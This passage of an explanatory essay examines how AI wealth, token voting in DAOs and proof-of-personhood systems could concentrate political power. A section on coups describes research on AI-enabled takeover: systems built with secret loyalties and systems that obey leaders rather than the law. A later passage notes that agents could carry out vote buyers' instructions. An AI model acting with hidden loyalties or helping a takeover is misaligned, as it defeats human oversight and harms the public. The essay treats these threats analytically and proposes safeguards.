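| 10 | 40.6% | 1% |
| 15 | 46.3% | 1% |
| 18 | 49.8% | 1% |
| 19 | 50.9% | 1% |
| 30 | 63.4% | 1% |

If votes follow capital, the group gains more than half of the votes in year 19 and can then decide everything by itself, provided its members agree. Everyone else's capital has grown by more than 150% by then, but they can no longer outvote the group.

The timing depends on the gap between the growth rates. If the group's capital grew by 7% a year, its share would not pass half until year 45. At 20%, which might be possible if AI made its owners rich very quickly, its share would pass half in year 7.

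These calculations fix the growth rates in advance, so they leave out the effect of votes on wealth. To include it, suppose that each percentage point of votes the group gains adds a sixth of a percentage point to its yearly growth, because it can choose more favourable rules. The group still starts out growing by 10% a year, but it is growing by more than 13% by the time it passes half of the votes, which now happens in year 15.

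A fairly modest tax could stop this. If the government took about 3.2% of the group's capital each year, or about 35% of its yearly income, and everyone else saved the proceeds, the group's share would stay at 30%. Under one person, one vote, the other 99% of people could pass the tax at any time. If votes followed capital, they could still pass it in year 18 if they all voted for it, but from year 19 the group could block it.

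Real wealth has concentrated much more slowly. The richest 1% of American households owned about 23% of the country's wealth in 1989 and own 31.7% now, which is close to the group's starting share in the example. Their wealth has therefore grown only about 1.2% a year faster than everyone else's. At that pace, a group with 30% would need about 70 years to reach half. The example is a warning about what could happen if AI widened the gap in growth rates, not a forecast.

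### When nobody can refuse an order

Owners with a majority of the votes would still need people to carry out their decisions, and those people could refuse. Anyone who tries to seize power by force faces the same problem. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automation could remove this check, along with workers' power to strike.

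In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described several ways in which AI could help a small group take over a country. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey them rather than the law. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later relies on. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and get the work of a huge expert staff without having to persuade any experts to help. The head of an AI company, a head of state or a general could attempt such a takeover.

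Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on the history of ordinary coups and on expectations about what AI will be able to do. A plotter would also need AI that reliably followed orders, which developers cannot yet guarantee. But a company or government could automate a system for ordinary reasons, and a later leader could misuse it.

At OpenAI in 2023, employees overturned the decision of a board that was supposed to protect the public, but they could use the same power to stop an executive who wanted to misuse the company's AI. Employees may soon lose some of this power. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If it succeeds, the company would depend much less on the researchers who might object.

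Possible safeguards include training AI systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the leaders of the company that made them. Independent experts could check systems for hidden loyalties before a government used them. Companies could give several groups access to their best models, so that no one group could use them in secret.

### Governments, competitors and heirs

There are good reasons to doubt that owners could get this far. Governments have far more physical force than companies. The special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic give their holders power only because courts enforce the companies' charters, and a legislature could change the law. California required binding commitments as a condition of approving OpenAI's restructuring, and Bracy reports that the state's attorney general was still investigating the company in 2026.

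This protection depends on the government being willing and able to use its force against the owners. A government that ran its army on one company's AI would be in a weak position to threaten that company. Owners also might not need to defeat the government if they could ally with it.

AI companies also compete, and the people who control them often disagree. In the 2026 midterms, they funded opposing camps. If the group in the example consisted of two equal rivals, each would have only about a quarter of the capital in year 19, and neither could rule without allies. But rivals might still unite against a tax on all of them.

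The leading companies are also less separate than they look:

- Google competes with Anthropic and owns 13.4% of it.
- Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and bought shares in Anthropic's private sale.
- SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios.

These ties give companies a financial interest in their rivals' success. Competition could also end if self-improving AI gave one company a lead that nobody else could close. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improving AI. Competition may therefore also push companies to automate the work of the researchers who could restrain them.

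Owners also make bad investments, give money away and divide their estates among their children. In the example, the group's share would stop rising if about 3.2% of its capital passed to other people each year, which would happen if fortunes stayed in the group for about 31 years on average. Inheritance within the same families wouldn't count, since the money would stay in the group. AI might also help the rich avoid the mistakes that used to make them lose their fortunes.

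Owners can keep control of a company after giving away most of their shares. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce their combined ownership from roughly 10% to 2%. They would still have 50.1% of the general votes because of a special share. But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, that share follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders, and it disappears if their group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

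The trust's special share has no expiry date. When the founders' share disappears, Anthropic's directors will move to staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but also makes a bad board slower to replace.

### Would generous owners be enough?

If AI produced enormous wealth, a few generous owners might be able to support everyone. Some promised gifts are already large. Anthropic has put about 847 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the price in its public sale, into a public benefit fund. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

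The foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 2.5 cents for every $100 it held. This is a poor guide to its future giving, because it had received its stake in the restructured company only in October, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. But it shows how much recipients would depend on the donors' timing and priorities. One benefit of such concentrated wealth is that a single generous owner could make a large difference even if the others gave nothing.

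Owners could give away enough to prevent poverty and still rule as an oligarchy. People who lived well on an owner's gifts would still have no way to stop the owner from changing the terms, or to choose who took over when the owner died. Gifts would protect people's freedom better if they were property that the donor could not take back.

### Elected governments could misuse AI too

One person, one vote does not remove the danger, because an elected leader could also use AI to stay in power. A president who won a fair election might command automated soldiers, use AI to watch opponents and fill the civil service with AI systems that follow every order. If voters chose someone else at the next election, their votes alone could not force the president to leave.

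Nationalising AI companies would remove the private owners but could make matters worse, because one leader would control both the economy's machines and the army. A safer arrangement would divide control over powerful AI among bodies that can block one another, such as a legislature, courts and independent inspectors. Military systems would need to obey the law, not only the commander. Voters would then have some protection between elections, and the next election would be more likely to decide who governs.

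## Has voting by token holdings escaped rule by the largest holders?

Some online organisations let anyone who holds their digital tokens vote on what the organisation does, and software carries out the result. They have no board of directors and no founder with special shares. In most of them, a handful of accounts have a majority of the votes, although supporters hoped this system would spread control more widely than companies do. Giving large holders fewer votes per token doesn't solve this if one person can split their tokens among many accounts.

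### From proposal to execution

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online organisation whose rules are computer programs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The programs control the organisation's money and services, and members change them by token voting. Many of the largest DAOs run financial services. Uniswap, for example, is an exchange for cryptocurrencies. Its procedure, which Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Blockchain Governance*, is typical:

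1. Members discuss an idea online and hold an informal trial vote.
2. Someone with at least 2.5 million tokens, or 0.25% of the supply, makes a formal proposal. It includes the code that will run if the proposal passes.
3. The software records how many tokens each account holds, and members vote for seven days.
4. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and at least 4% of all tokens take part.
5. After a delay, which gives people time to check the code, the software runs it.

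Members can also lend their votes to a delegate while keeping their tokens. Many DAOs have a small committee that can pause the system or cancel a decision in an emergency. A DAO can therefore be open at one stage and closed at another. At Uniswap, for example, anyone may join the discussion, but few people have the 2.5 million tokens needed at a later stage.

### Who votes?

Token holdings are usually unequal from the start. Early investors, foundations and large funds often own a large part of the supply, as *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes. The financial DAOs Uniswap and Lido allocated 17.8% and 22.18% of their tokens to investors.

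Most tokens also go unused. Falk and colleagues examined votes at four DAOs between 2020 and 2022, and found that about 5% of tokens took part in a typical vote:

| DAO | Votes studied | Average number of voters | Share of all tokens cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 130 | 122 | 3.2% |
| Compound | 141 | 72 | 7.7% |
| Lido | 149 | 6.5 | 5.6% |
| Uniswap | 29 | 773 | 4.6% |

In most of these votes, the three or four largest voters together held a majority. If 5% of tokens are voted, someone who votes another 6% can outvote everyone else.

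Newer and broader data show a similar pattern. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for 54 DAOs, collected in October 2026. Turnout in the median DAO was 4.3% of tokens. The median share of delegated votes was 42% for the largest delegate and 98% for the ten largest combined. In at least half of the DAOs, one or two delegates had enough for a majority.

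A minimum turnout is meant to stop a few people from deciding for everyone. Madhwal and colleagues could compare delegated votes with the minimum turnout in 38 DAOs. In 24 of them, the largest delegate could meet the minimum alone. In another 11, all the delegates together had too few votes to meet it. DAOs with more valuable tokens had more holders and delegates, but their votes were not clearly more evenly spread.

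All these figures count accounts, not people. One person may have several accounts, which would make control more concentrated than it looks. But a delegate may represent thousands of small holders, who can take their votes back. Economists at the European Central Bank (2026) could not identify many of the top voters at four large DAOs or connect them to the tokens' owners.

Large holders sometimes lose. The investment firm a16z opposed a plan to extend Uniswap to another blockchain, but other members outvoted it, including some of the delegates to whom it had lent votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, cites a study of 872 of them in which founders, developers and other insiders could usually decide votes by themselves in only 7.5%. Most DAOs are closer to being ruled by a few large holders than by one.

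### How protection against takeovers concentrates votes

Low turnout makes a DAO easier to take over. In November 2023, when few members of the investment DAO Indexed Finance were paying attention, someone bought its tokens and tried to use the votes to seize its treasury. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prominent member raised the alarm and others voted down the attacker's proposal at the last minute. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome, in which the DAO had to destroy its own treasury to keep it from the attacker.

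Of 28 attacks on DAOs that Pahari and colleagues cite from earlier research, 10 relied on buying tokens to gain votes. Some DAOs therefore require members to lock up their tokens before voting. An attacker who drains the treasury is then stuck with tokens that have lost their value. The defence seems to work, since Pahari and colleagues found no such attack on any DAO that used it.

But locking up tokens is unpopular. At Curve, a financial DAO, members get the most votes and the largest share of the profits if they lock their tokens for four years. Many instead use an intermediary called Convex, which locks the tokens for them and gives them a replacement they can sell at any time. The members still receive most of the profits, but Convex gets the votes. It now has 53% of the votes at Curve, and similar intermediaries have 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer.

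Registration has a similar effect. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 36 require accounts to register before they can vote, and on average only 21% of the tokens in members' hands are registered. Cryptocurrency exchanges hold many of the unregistered tokens in their own accounts on behalf of customers. The exchange Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022 but withdrew because of an outcry. This kept one company from gaining many votes, but its customers could not use those votes either.

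Overall, the ten largest holders had more than half of the votes in 39 of the 48 DAOs. Delegation, which was meant to help people who have no time to vote, raised the combined share of the ten largest voters by more than five percentage points in about a fifth of the DAOs.

### Voting on the quality of AI

DAO-style governance has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). The best-known attempt is Bittensor, a network that pays people in tokens for supplying AI services. It is divided into separate markets called subnets, each for one task, such as generating text or images. In March 2026 there were 128 subnets with up to 256 participants each, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Participants called miners do the task, and others called validators score their work. The network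 then creates new tokens and gives 41% to the miners, 41% to the validators and their backers, and 18% to the subnet's owner.

The scores work like a token vote on whose AI is best. Each Bittensor validator's score counts in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its supporters have locked up. The software finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake would support, and lowers any higher score to that level.

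Suppose three validators have 60%, 30% and 10% of the stake, and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The two validators who gave scores above 0.2 hold only 40% of the stake, so the software lowers their scores to 0.2. This protects the network against a small group that gives its friends high scores, but it also lets a validator with most of the stake keep any miner's score low.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) covers 64 subnets and more than 121,000 accounts from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts could form a majority. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

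Miners' rewards also followed their stake more closely than the quality of their work, as measured by trust scores. The correlation with rewards was 0.5 to 0.8 for stake and only 0.1 to 0.3 for trust scores. This does not prove that miners were buying rewards, because the formula pays them for their scores and not for their own stake. Successful miners may simply have kept their earnings in the network. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets.

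Token holders have less say over the network's own rules. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes an earlier design in which three employees of the Opentensor Foundation made proposals and a senate of validators approved them. A senator needed more than 2% of all stake, so there could never be more than 49. Bittensor has since removed the senate. Its current documentation, also titled *Governance*, states that there is no on-chain voting and that the foundation controls changes to the software through three keys it holds.

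A replacement was still only planned in mid-2026. Under the plan, about 20 selected people could make proposals, and two members of a three-person committee would first have to approve each one. Up to 32 reviewers, the top 16 subnet owners and the top 16 validators by stake, could then block it. If they did nothing, the proposal would take effect after two days, according to Taostats' *Governance* (2026). This would spread control beyond the foundation, but only to the largest participants.

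### Splitting one fortune among many accounts

Many people have suggested that DAOs should give large holders fewer votes per token. The most popular proposal, borrowed from quadratic voting, gives √w votes to an account with w tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens would have 100 votes, only ten times as many as someone with 100 tokens.

This works only if each person has one account. On most blockchains anyone can open as many as they like, without giving a name. If someone spreads w tokens evenly over n accounts, each account has w/n tokens and the total number of votes is

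n × √(w/n) = √(nw)

Under quadratic voting, a person who splits their tokens evenly across four accounts doubles their votes, and splitting them across 100 accounts multiplies their votes by ten. This is a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as several.

People in the field already knew about this trick, but some designers hoped that fees would make it too expensive. Moving tokens to a new account and casting a vote both cost money. Bennett and colleagues at Circle Research worked out how much difference these costs make.

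Suppose each account costs one token to set up and use. A person with 10,000 tokens could divide them in these ways:

| Accounts | Tokens spent on fees | Tokens left in each account | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9,999 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 995 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 0.25 | 4,000 |

The best choice is 5,000 accounts. Half of the tokens go on fees, but the person has 5,000 votes instead of 100. In general, with A tokens and a cost of c per account, the number of votes is n√(A/n − c). This is highest when n = A/(2c), which gives

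A / (2√c)

There is no square root over A in this formula. Twice as many tokens bring twice as many votes, as under ordinary token voting.

Honest small holders are now worse off than they would be with one vote per token. Someone with 100 tokens in one account has about 10 votes, while a person who splits 100 times as many tokens across accounts has 500 times as many votes, rather than 100 times as many. The small holder could split their tokens too, but that would only bring the ratio back to 100.

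Higher fees don't solve the problem. Holding the person with 10,000 tokens to 100 votes would take a fee of 2,500 tokens per account, which would prevent anyone with less than that from voting. Someone with a million tokens could still get 10,000 votes by splitting them across accounts, ten times the 1,000 that the square-root rule is meant to allow.

### The general theorem

Bennett and colleagues prove that the failure extends far beyond square roots. Take any rule under which an account with some number of tokens, m, gets a positive number of votes, f(m). If each account costs c, someone with a tokens can fill at least a/(m + c) accounts, rounded down, and cast

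⌊a / (m + c)⌋ × f(m)

votes. This grows in proportion to a, whatever the rule does with larger accounts. A one-off cost of preparing the attack makes no lasting difference, because it becomes trivial for a large enough fortune.

A cap on votes fails for the same reason. Suppose one token gives one vote, but no account can cast more than 10. If opening an account costs one token in fees, a person with 10,000 tokens can open 909 accounts, put 10 tokens in each, and cast 9,090 votes. Giving every account one vote fails too, because the same person could afford almost 10,000 accounts.

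Lui and Sun propose a cap for Bittensor that would count each account's stake only up to the 88th percentile. In their data, this raises the share of accounts needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. But they applied the cap to existing accounts, whose owners had no reason to split their tokens across several accounts. Splitting would be harder within a subnet because each has a limited number of places, but a rich holder could still compete for more than one.

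Bennett and colleagues also prove an upper limit for rules that give fewer extra votes for each further token. An attacker's votes cannot exceed κ(a − p), where p is the one-off cost and κ is the highest value of f(x)/(x + c) for any permitted account size x. With enough tokens, the attacker gets very close to this limit. For the square-root rule with a cost of one token, κ is one-half, which gives the 5,000 votes in the example. Changing the rule or the fee changes κ, but votes still rise in proportion to wealth.

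The theorem rests on a few assumptions:

- An account's votes depend only on how many tokens it contains.
- Anyone can open new accounts, and nobody can tell which ones belong to the same person.
- Each extra account costs about the same as the one before.
- The attacker wants as many votes as possible and doesn't mind if the tokens lose value.

The third assumption is harder to change than it may look. If each additional account cost a person more than the last, splitting would eventually stop being worthwhile, but the software would have to know which accounts belonged to the same person. Waiting periods and refundable deposits don't need this information, but a patient attacker can prepare the accounts months in advance and get the deposits back. Investigators can sometimes connect accounts by following the money between them, which makes an attack riskier, though a careful attacker can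 hide the links.

### Fifty real votes

Bennett and colleagues then estimated what the attack would cost in practice. They took the ten most recent completed proposals at each of five DAOs, as of April 2026, and recalculated everyone's votes under different rules. For each proposal they worked out how much an attacker would have to spend to match the votes of all the real voters combined, using token prices and transaction fees from the time. These are the averages:

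| DAO | One vote per token | Square root of tokens | Fourth root of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $1,300 |

The square-root rule makes an attack between about 1,200 and 4,000 times cheaper. The fourth root, which is meant to restrain large holders more, makes it cheaper still at all five DAOs. Nearly all of the attacker's advantage comes from splitting tokens across accounts, since keeping the $74,900 in one Uniswap account would give about 1/259 of the votes needed.

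These numbers apply only if the other members do not respond to the attack. More members would probably vote if they saw thousands of new accounts backing a proposal, and the delay before execution might give them time to stop it. The calculation also assumes that the real voters keep their tokens in their existing accounts. If they all split their tokens as effectively as the attacker, the attacker would again need about as many tokens as all of them combined, and the square-root rule would only have made everyone pay fees.

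Ordinary token voting does surprisingly well in this comparison because, although it gives control to the largest holders, an outsider has to spend millions to overrule them. The $302.6 million estimate for Uniswap is probably too low, since buying that many tokens would raise their price.

### A rule that counts only money

Suppose 100 accounts in a DAO hold 100 tokens each. They might belong to 100 people or to one person with 10,000 tokens. A rule based only on balances has to give the accounts the same number of votes in both cases, so it cannot give 100 small holders more influence than one large holder with the same total. To reduce the influence of wealth, the DAO needs to know which accounts belong to the same person.

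Countries and companies usually know more about their voters than a DAO does. Prussian officials had lists of taxpayers, which made it hard for one man to vote several times by posing as several people. But even when officials know each voter's legal identity, an owner could get around a cap like Sweden's by splitting a business into several companies. A similar cap on AI owners would need reliable records of who ultimately controlled each company.

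Bennett and colleagues conclude that DAOs should combine softer voting rules with some proof that each account belongs to a different person, or with a second vote under another rule. Only two of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied check identities. Nexus Mutual, which offers a form of insurance, requires an identity check before anyone can own its tokens, and 72% of its tokens are registered to vote. Goldfinch, a lending DAO, lets anyone own tokens but checks the identity of people who want to vote, and only 0.43% of its tokens are registered.

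## What does one verified person, one vote require?

Like a DAO that wants to limit its largest holders, anyone who runs an equal vote online has to know which accounts belong to the same person. Proof of personhood is a method of showing that an account belongs to one living human who holds no other account. It does the job of an electoral roll, but a fair vote needs more than an accurate roll:

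- Each person counts once.
- Everyone who is entitled to vote can do so.
- Nobody else can find out how a person voted.
- Nobody can buy or rent a person's vote.

Some of these goals conflict. A stricter check catches more people who try to register twice, but it also turns away more honest people. Organisers need a record of who has voted, but a carelessly kept record can reveal how they voted.

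Each of the main methods relies on something that one person can't easily have twice:

| Method | What prevents a second vote | Who may be left out | How people could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | A state register | People without papers | Officials invent voters |
| Iris scans | A comparison with everyone already enrolled | People who can't or won't have a scan | The scanner misses some duplicates |
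| Vouching | Members confirm that they know a newcomer | People who know no members | Members vouch for invented people |
| Meetings held at the same time | Nobody can be in two places at once | People who are ill, working or caring for someone | Organisers invent guests |
| Linked accounts | Several convincing online histories take a lot of work | People who rarely go online | People buy old accounts |

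### State registers and hidden identities

State registers cover far more people than any private system. India's Aadhaar system has enrolled more than 1.3 billion people and uses fingerprints and iris scans to find duplicates. But the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. Requiring official proof to vote would exclude many of them, and a dishonest government could withhold it from its opponents.

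A digital document can show that someone is entitled to vote without revealing who they are. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025) describes a voting system based on the European Union's digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents. It works roughly like this:

1. The voter's wallet gives an official checker the unique number that the state uses for that citizen.
2. The checker looks in a private register to see whether this citizen already has a voting credential for the election, and issues one if not.
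3. The voter's phone combines a secret number, s, with the election's number, e, to produce a code, H(s, e). H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.
4. The phone sends the code with the vote. If the person votes again, the phone produces the same code, so the software can reject the second vote.

Each election has a different number and produces a different code, so outsiders can't track a person from one election to the next. A personhood credential uses this principle to prove that its holder is a unique person without revealing which one. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes that trusted authorities issue such credentials, which could also confirm facts such as the holder's age.

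The mathematics can't show that the authority issuing the credentials is honest. If it secretly issues 1,000 credentials to itself, it has 1,000 votes, and the privacy that protects real voters makes fake voters harder to find.

### Scanning irises

World, an identity project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, verifies people without identity documents. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes its Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human. The person then receives a World ID. If voting required a World ID, a company with close ties to the owners of AI would decide who was on the electoral roll.

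About 17.9 million people, or roughly one in 460 worldwide, had signed up by April 2026, according to company figures in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Only about 1.1 million of them were in North America.

In April 2025, World had 26.1 million ID holders but had scanned the irises of only 12.35 million, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. The later enrolment figure of 17.9 million is therefore probably the number of people scanned. Services that use World ID can also accept a selfie or a government document instead, and a selfie is weaker evidence that someone has only one account.

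An iris scanner can fail to recognise someone who has already enrolled, which gives that person a second vote. It can also wrongly match a newcomer to someone already enrolled, which prevents the newcomer from registering. In 2018 NIST, the American standards agency, reported tests in which the best system searched a list of 160,000 people. It missed about 1 in 150 of the people on the list and wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 of those who weren't. At that miss rate, if a million enrolled people tried to register again, about 6,700 would succeed.

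Wrongful rejections become more common as the list grows, because the system compares each newcomer with everyone already on it. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and N people have enrolled, the chance of rejecting an honest newcomer is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Early in the project, World's designers made a conservative estimate that f would be one in a million outside the laboratory, according to a copy of the project's white paper published by World DAO. If the system also required a second, independent match that was equally accurate, f would fall to one in a trillion:

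| People already enrolled | Newcomers rejected if f is one in a million | Newcomers rejected if f is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in a million |
| 17.9 million | Nearly all | 1 in 56,000 |
| 8 billion | Nearly all | 0.8% |

Even with a false match rate of one in a trillion comparisons, the system would wrongly reject about 32 million people while enrolling 8 billion. Requiring two matches before rejecting someone would also let more duplicates through, raising the share of true matches missed from the 0.5% the designers expected to about 1%.

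These are estimates from the design stage, and results from India were much better. In 2012 India's identity authority reported that, with 84 million people enrolled, the system wrongly flagged 0.057% of newcomers as duplicates and missed 0.035% of real duplicates. India used fingerprints as well as irises. This suggests that biometric checks can work for a whole country, but a large electorate would still need staff to hear appeals from people the system rejects.

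### Regulators and paid scans

World has usually given people its own digital token for a scan, and regulators in several countries have decided that this reward made people's consent invalid. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Kenya's data commissioner later confirmed the deletion, according to the OECD's *Worldcoin Ordered to Delete Biometric Data Collected from Kenyans* (2026). In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy regulator ordered the project to stop because it considered the tokens an "undue influence", as Torpey reports.

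In November 2025 Thailand ordered the company to stop scanning irises and delete the scans of 1.2 million people, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*. Thai investigators found that most participants were attracted by the token and either misunderstood the consent they were giving or did not know that the law required it, according to the Department of Special Investigation's *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026).

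Colombia went furthest. *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the country's regulator rejected the companies' appeals and permanently shut down all their data processing there. The companies also had to delete every iris code. The regulator held that encrypting biometric data or splitting it into fragments doesn't make it anonymous if the system can still single out an individual.

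That last point is a problem for any biometric voting system, because counting each person once means singling people out. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, reasoned similarly in its *Advertencia* (2026), a warning it sent to World's operator in February. It thought the iris code was probably biometric data, because the code is meant to check whether someone has registered before. The agency also said the operator must consider non-biometric methods that work equally well. It was warning of possible violations and did not find that the company had broken the law. The company had told the agency that it would test rewards such as digital subscriptions in Spain instead of tokens.

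A government could pass a law on biometric voting instead of relying on paid consent, but it would still have to decide what to do about people who refused a scan. Once a system deletes someone's iris code, it can't recognise them if they return, so they may be able to get a second credential unless the organisers cancel the old one.

### Vouching, meetings and tests

Vouching networks rely on existing members to verify newcomers, without identity documents or biometric scans. In Ğ1, a small digital currency used mostly in France, five members must confirm that they know a newcomer. Five conspiring members can therefore admit someone who doesn't exist, and each invented member can help vouch for the next. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) simulates such attacks on Ğ1, which had 2,590 members in April 2020, using 100,000 random groups of five attackers.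 Limiting how often each member can vouch slows the admission of both fake and real people.

Some systems require everyone to attend a meeting. If all the meetings take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, so the organisers don't need names or biometrics. But people would have to keep attending to prove that they were still alive and had only one account. Turnout would probably be lowest among people who would be harmed most by losing their vote, such as carers and people who work at weekends.

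*TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a proposal for a democratic online system, notes that proof of personhood through vouching or meetings is not yet used on a large scale. It also describes Human Passport (formerly Gitcoin Passport), which gathers evidence from a person's other accounts. This makes fake voters more expensive, but a rich attacker could still pay for them.

Tests that only humans can pass today are a poor basis for a future electorate. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes Idena, a blockchain that gives participants a Turing test to prove that they are human and unique. AGI could presumably pass the test.

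### Why a verified person can still rent out an account

Proof of personhood establishes that a human being enrolled once, but not that this person makes up their own mind about each vote. They might sell their credential, lend their phone or vote as a buyer tells them to.

Suppose an online organisation has 10,000 verified members and $10 million, and 500 members vote on a typical question. Someone who rents 501 other members' accounts for $20 each can outvote them for $10,020. The takeover would cost more than the treasury holds only if the price reached about $20,000 per account. Bennett and colleagues likewise conclude that verification solves the problem in token voting only if obtaining enough credentials costs more than control is worth.

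Verification still makes an attack harder, because the attacker must rent each account from a different person, who might demand more money or tell the other members. Someone who can open accounts freely needs no accomplices. But in an economy where most people had little income, many might accept $20, and an owner could afford to offer much more.

Checking a person's face more often would not solve this. World's system for Zoom compares the Orb's photograph, a new selfie and the live video. Torpey reports that one successful check keeps a "Human" badge active for 24 hours by default, and that an employer can extend this to 30 days. Even a check at the moment of voting would show only that the right person was present, which someone paid for their vote could still prove.

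World also lets people pass their proofs to an AI agent, which can present them to other services (Abrams, 2026, *World launches World ID suite for banks*). The agent could help someone vote as they wish, but it could also follow a vote buyer's instructions, and a single program could manage thousands of rented accounts. Proof that a human authorised the agent doesn't show whose wishes it is carrying out.

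People may also lose control of an account without being paid. Analysts at INSS, a research institute at the American military's National Defense University, warn that hostile groups could acquire World IDs without the users' knowledge. They also warn that bots with falsified IDs could pose as people.

The best protection against vote buying is still the polling booth, where a buyer can't check how anyone votes. A vote from home is easier to sell because the buyer can watch the screen. Estonia lets people replace their online vote as often as they like, and if they later vote on paper, only the paper vote counts. This protects a voter who can get to a polling station without the buyer noticing, but an organisation that exists only online has no polling stations.

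### What if a country could manufacture voters?

So far, the people to be counted have been ordinary humans, whose numbers change slowly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its authors call work in progress, considers what might happen if numbers could change quickly. It imagines a group of countries that build AGI together:

1. The project's governing board has the final say over the AGI's behaviour.
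2. AGI quickly develops into superintelligence, which gives the project an enormous lead over everyone else.
3. The project can automate the economy, build an army and disarm its rivals, so it becomes in effect a world government.
4. The board's voting rule then decides who governs the world.

AGI might also make rapid population growth possible, through artificial wombs and robots that raise children, or through digital citizens. If each person in the project's member countries had one vote, whichever country grew fastest could take control.

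Suppose a country has 10% of the coalition's people. If its population grows by 10% a year and the rest of the coalition's by 1%, it will have a majority of the people in 26 years. With a voting age of 18, it would take longer to gain a majority of the voters. If the country instead doubles its population every month by creating digital citizens who can vote immediately, it will have a majority in the fourth month.

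To stop the race to grow, Forethought proposes fixing each country's voting weight in advance. Equal weights would also stop it, but they would greatly favour small countries. Forethought estimates that about 100 countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting weight per person as the United States. The note therefore proposes unequal weights that initially track population more closely.

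The authors admit that these weights could drift far away from population. Suppose two of the members start with 50 million people and 50 votes each. One grows to 450 million and the other stays the same:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Later population | 50 million | 450 million |
| Votes under the fixed rule | 50 | 50 |
| Votes per million people | 1 | 0.11 |
| Combined 100 votes if divided by population | 10 | 90 |

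A person in country A has nine times the voting weight of a person in country B. The rule has worked as intended if B created most of its new citizens to win votes, but it is unfair to them if they were refugees or ordinary children. Britain kept fixed weights for centuries while its population shifted. Before the reform of 1832, Old Sarum had almost no inhabitants but two members of Parliament, while Manchester had no member of its own.

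Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it. That would limit the drift, but a promise to reset the weights by population would encourage countries to grow their populations as much as possible before the reset. Fixed weights between countries also wouldn't limit population growth inside them. If each country chose its representative by giving every citizen an equal vote, a party could still take over by creating supporters.

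### A million voters and two million copies

The danger is clearest with a digital person who can copy themselves. Suppose one voter in a country of a million voters makes two million copies who agree with the original about everything.

| Rule | Total votes in the country | Votes for the original and copies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy has one vote | 3,000,000 | 2,000,001 | 66.7% |
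| The original and copies share one vote | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% |

With a vote for every copy, 999,999 copies would be enough for a majority. If each cost $5 to create and run until polling day, winning the election would cost about $5 million. Someone with twice as much money could make twice as many copies, so one person, one vote would become a form of wealth-weighted voting, as softer token rules do when people can split their tokens among accounts. A secret ballot would not help because the copies, unlike rented voters, would sincerely support their maker.

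If copies share one vote with the original, a person gains no votes by copying themselves. But if the copies lived separate lives, they might come to want different things. Two-thirds of the country's people would then share a single vote because of a decision that only the original made.

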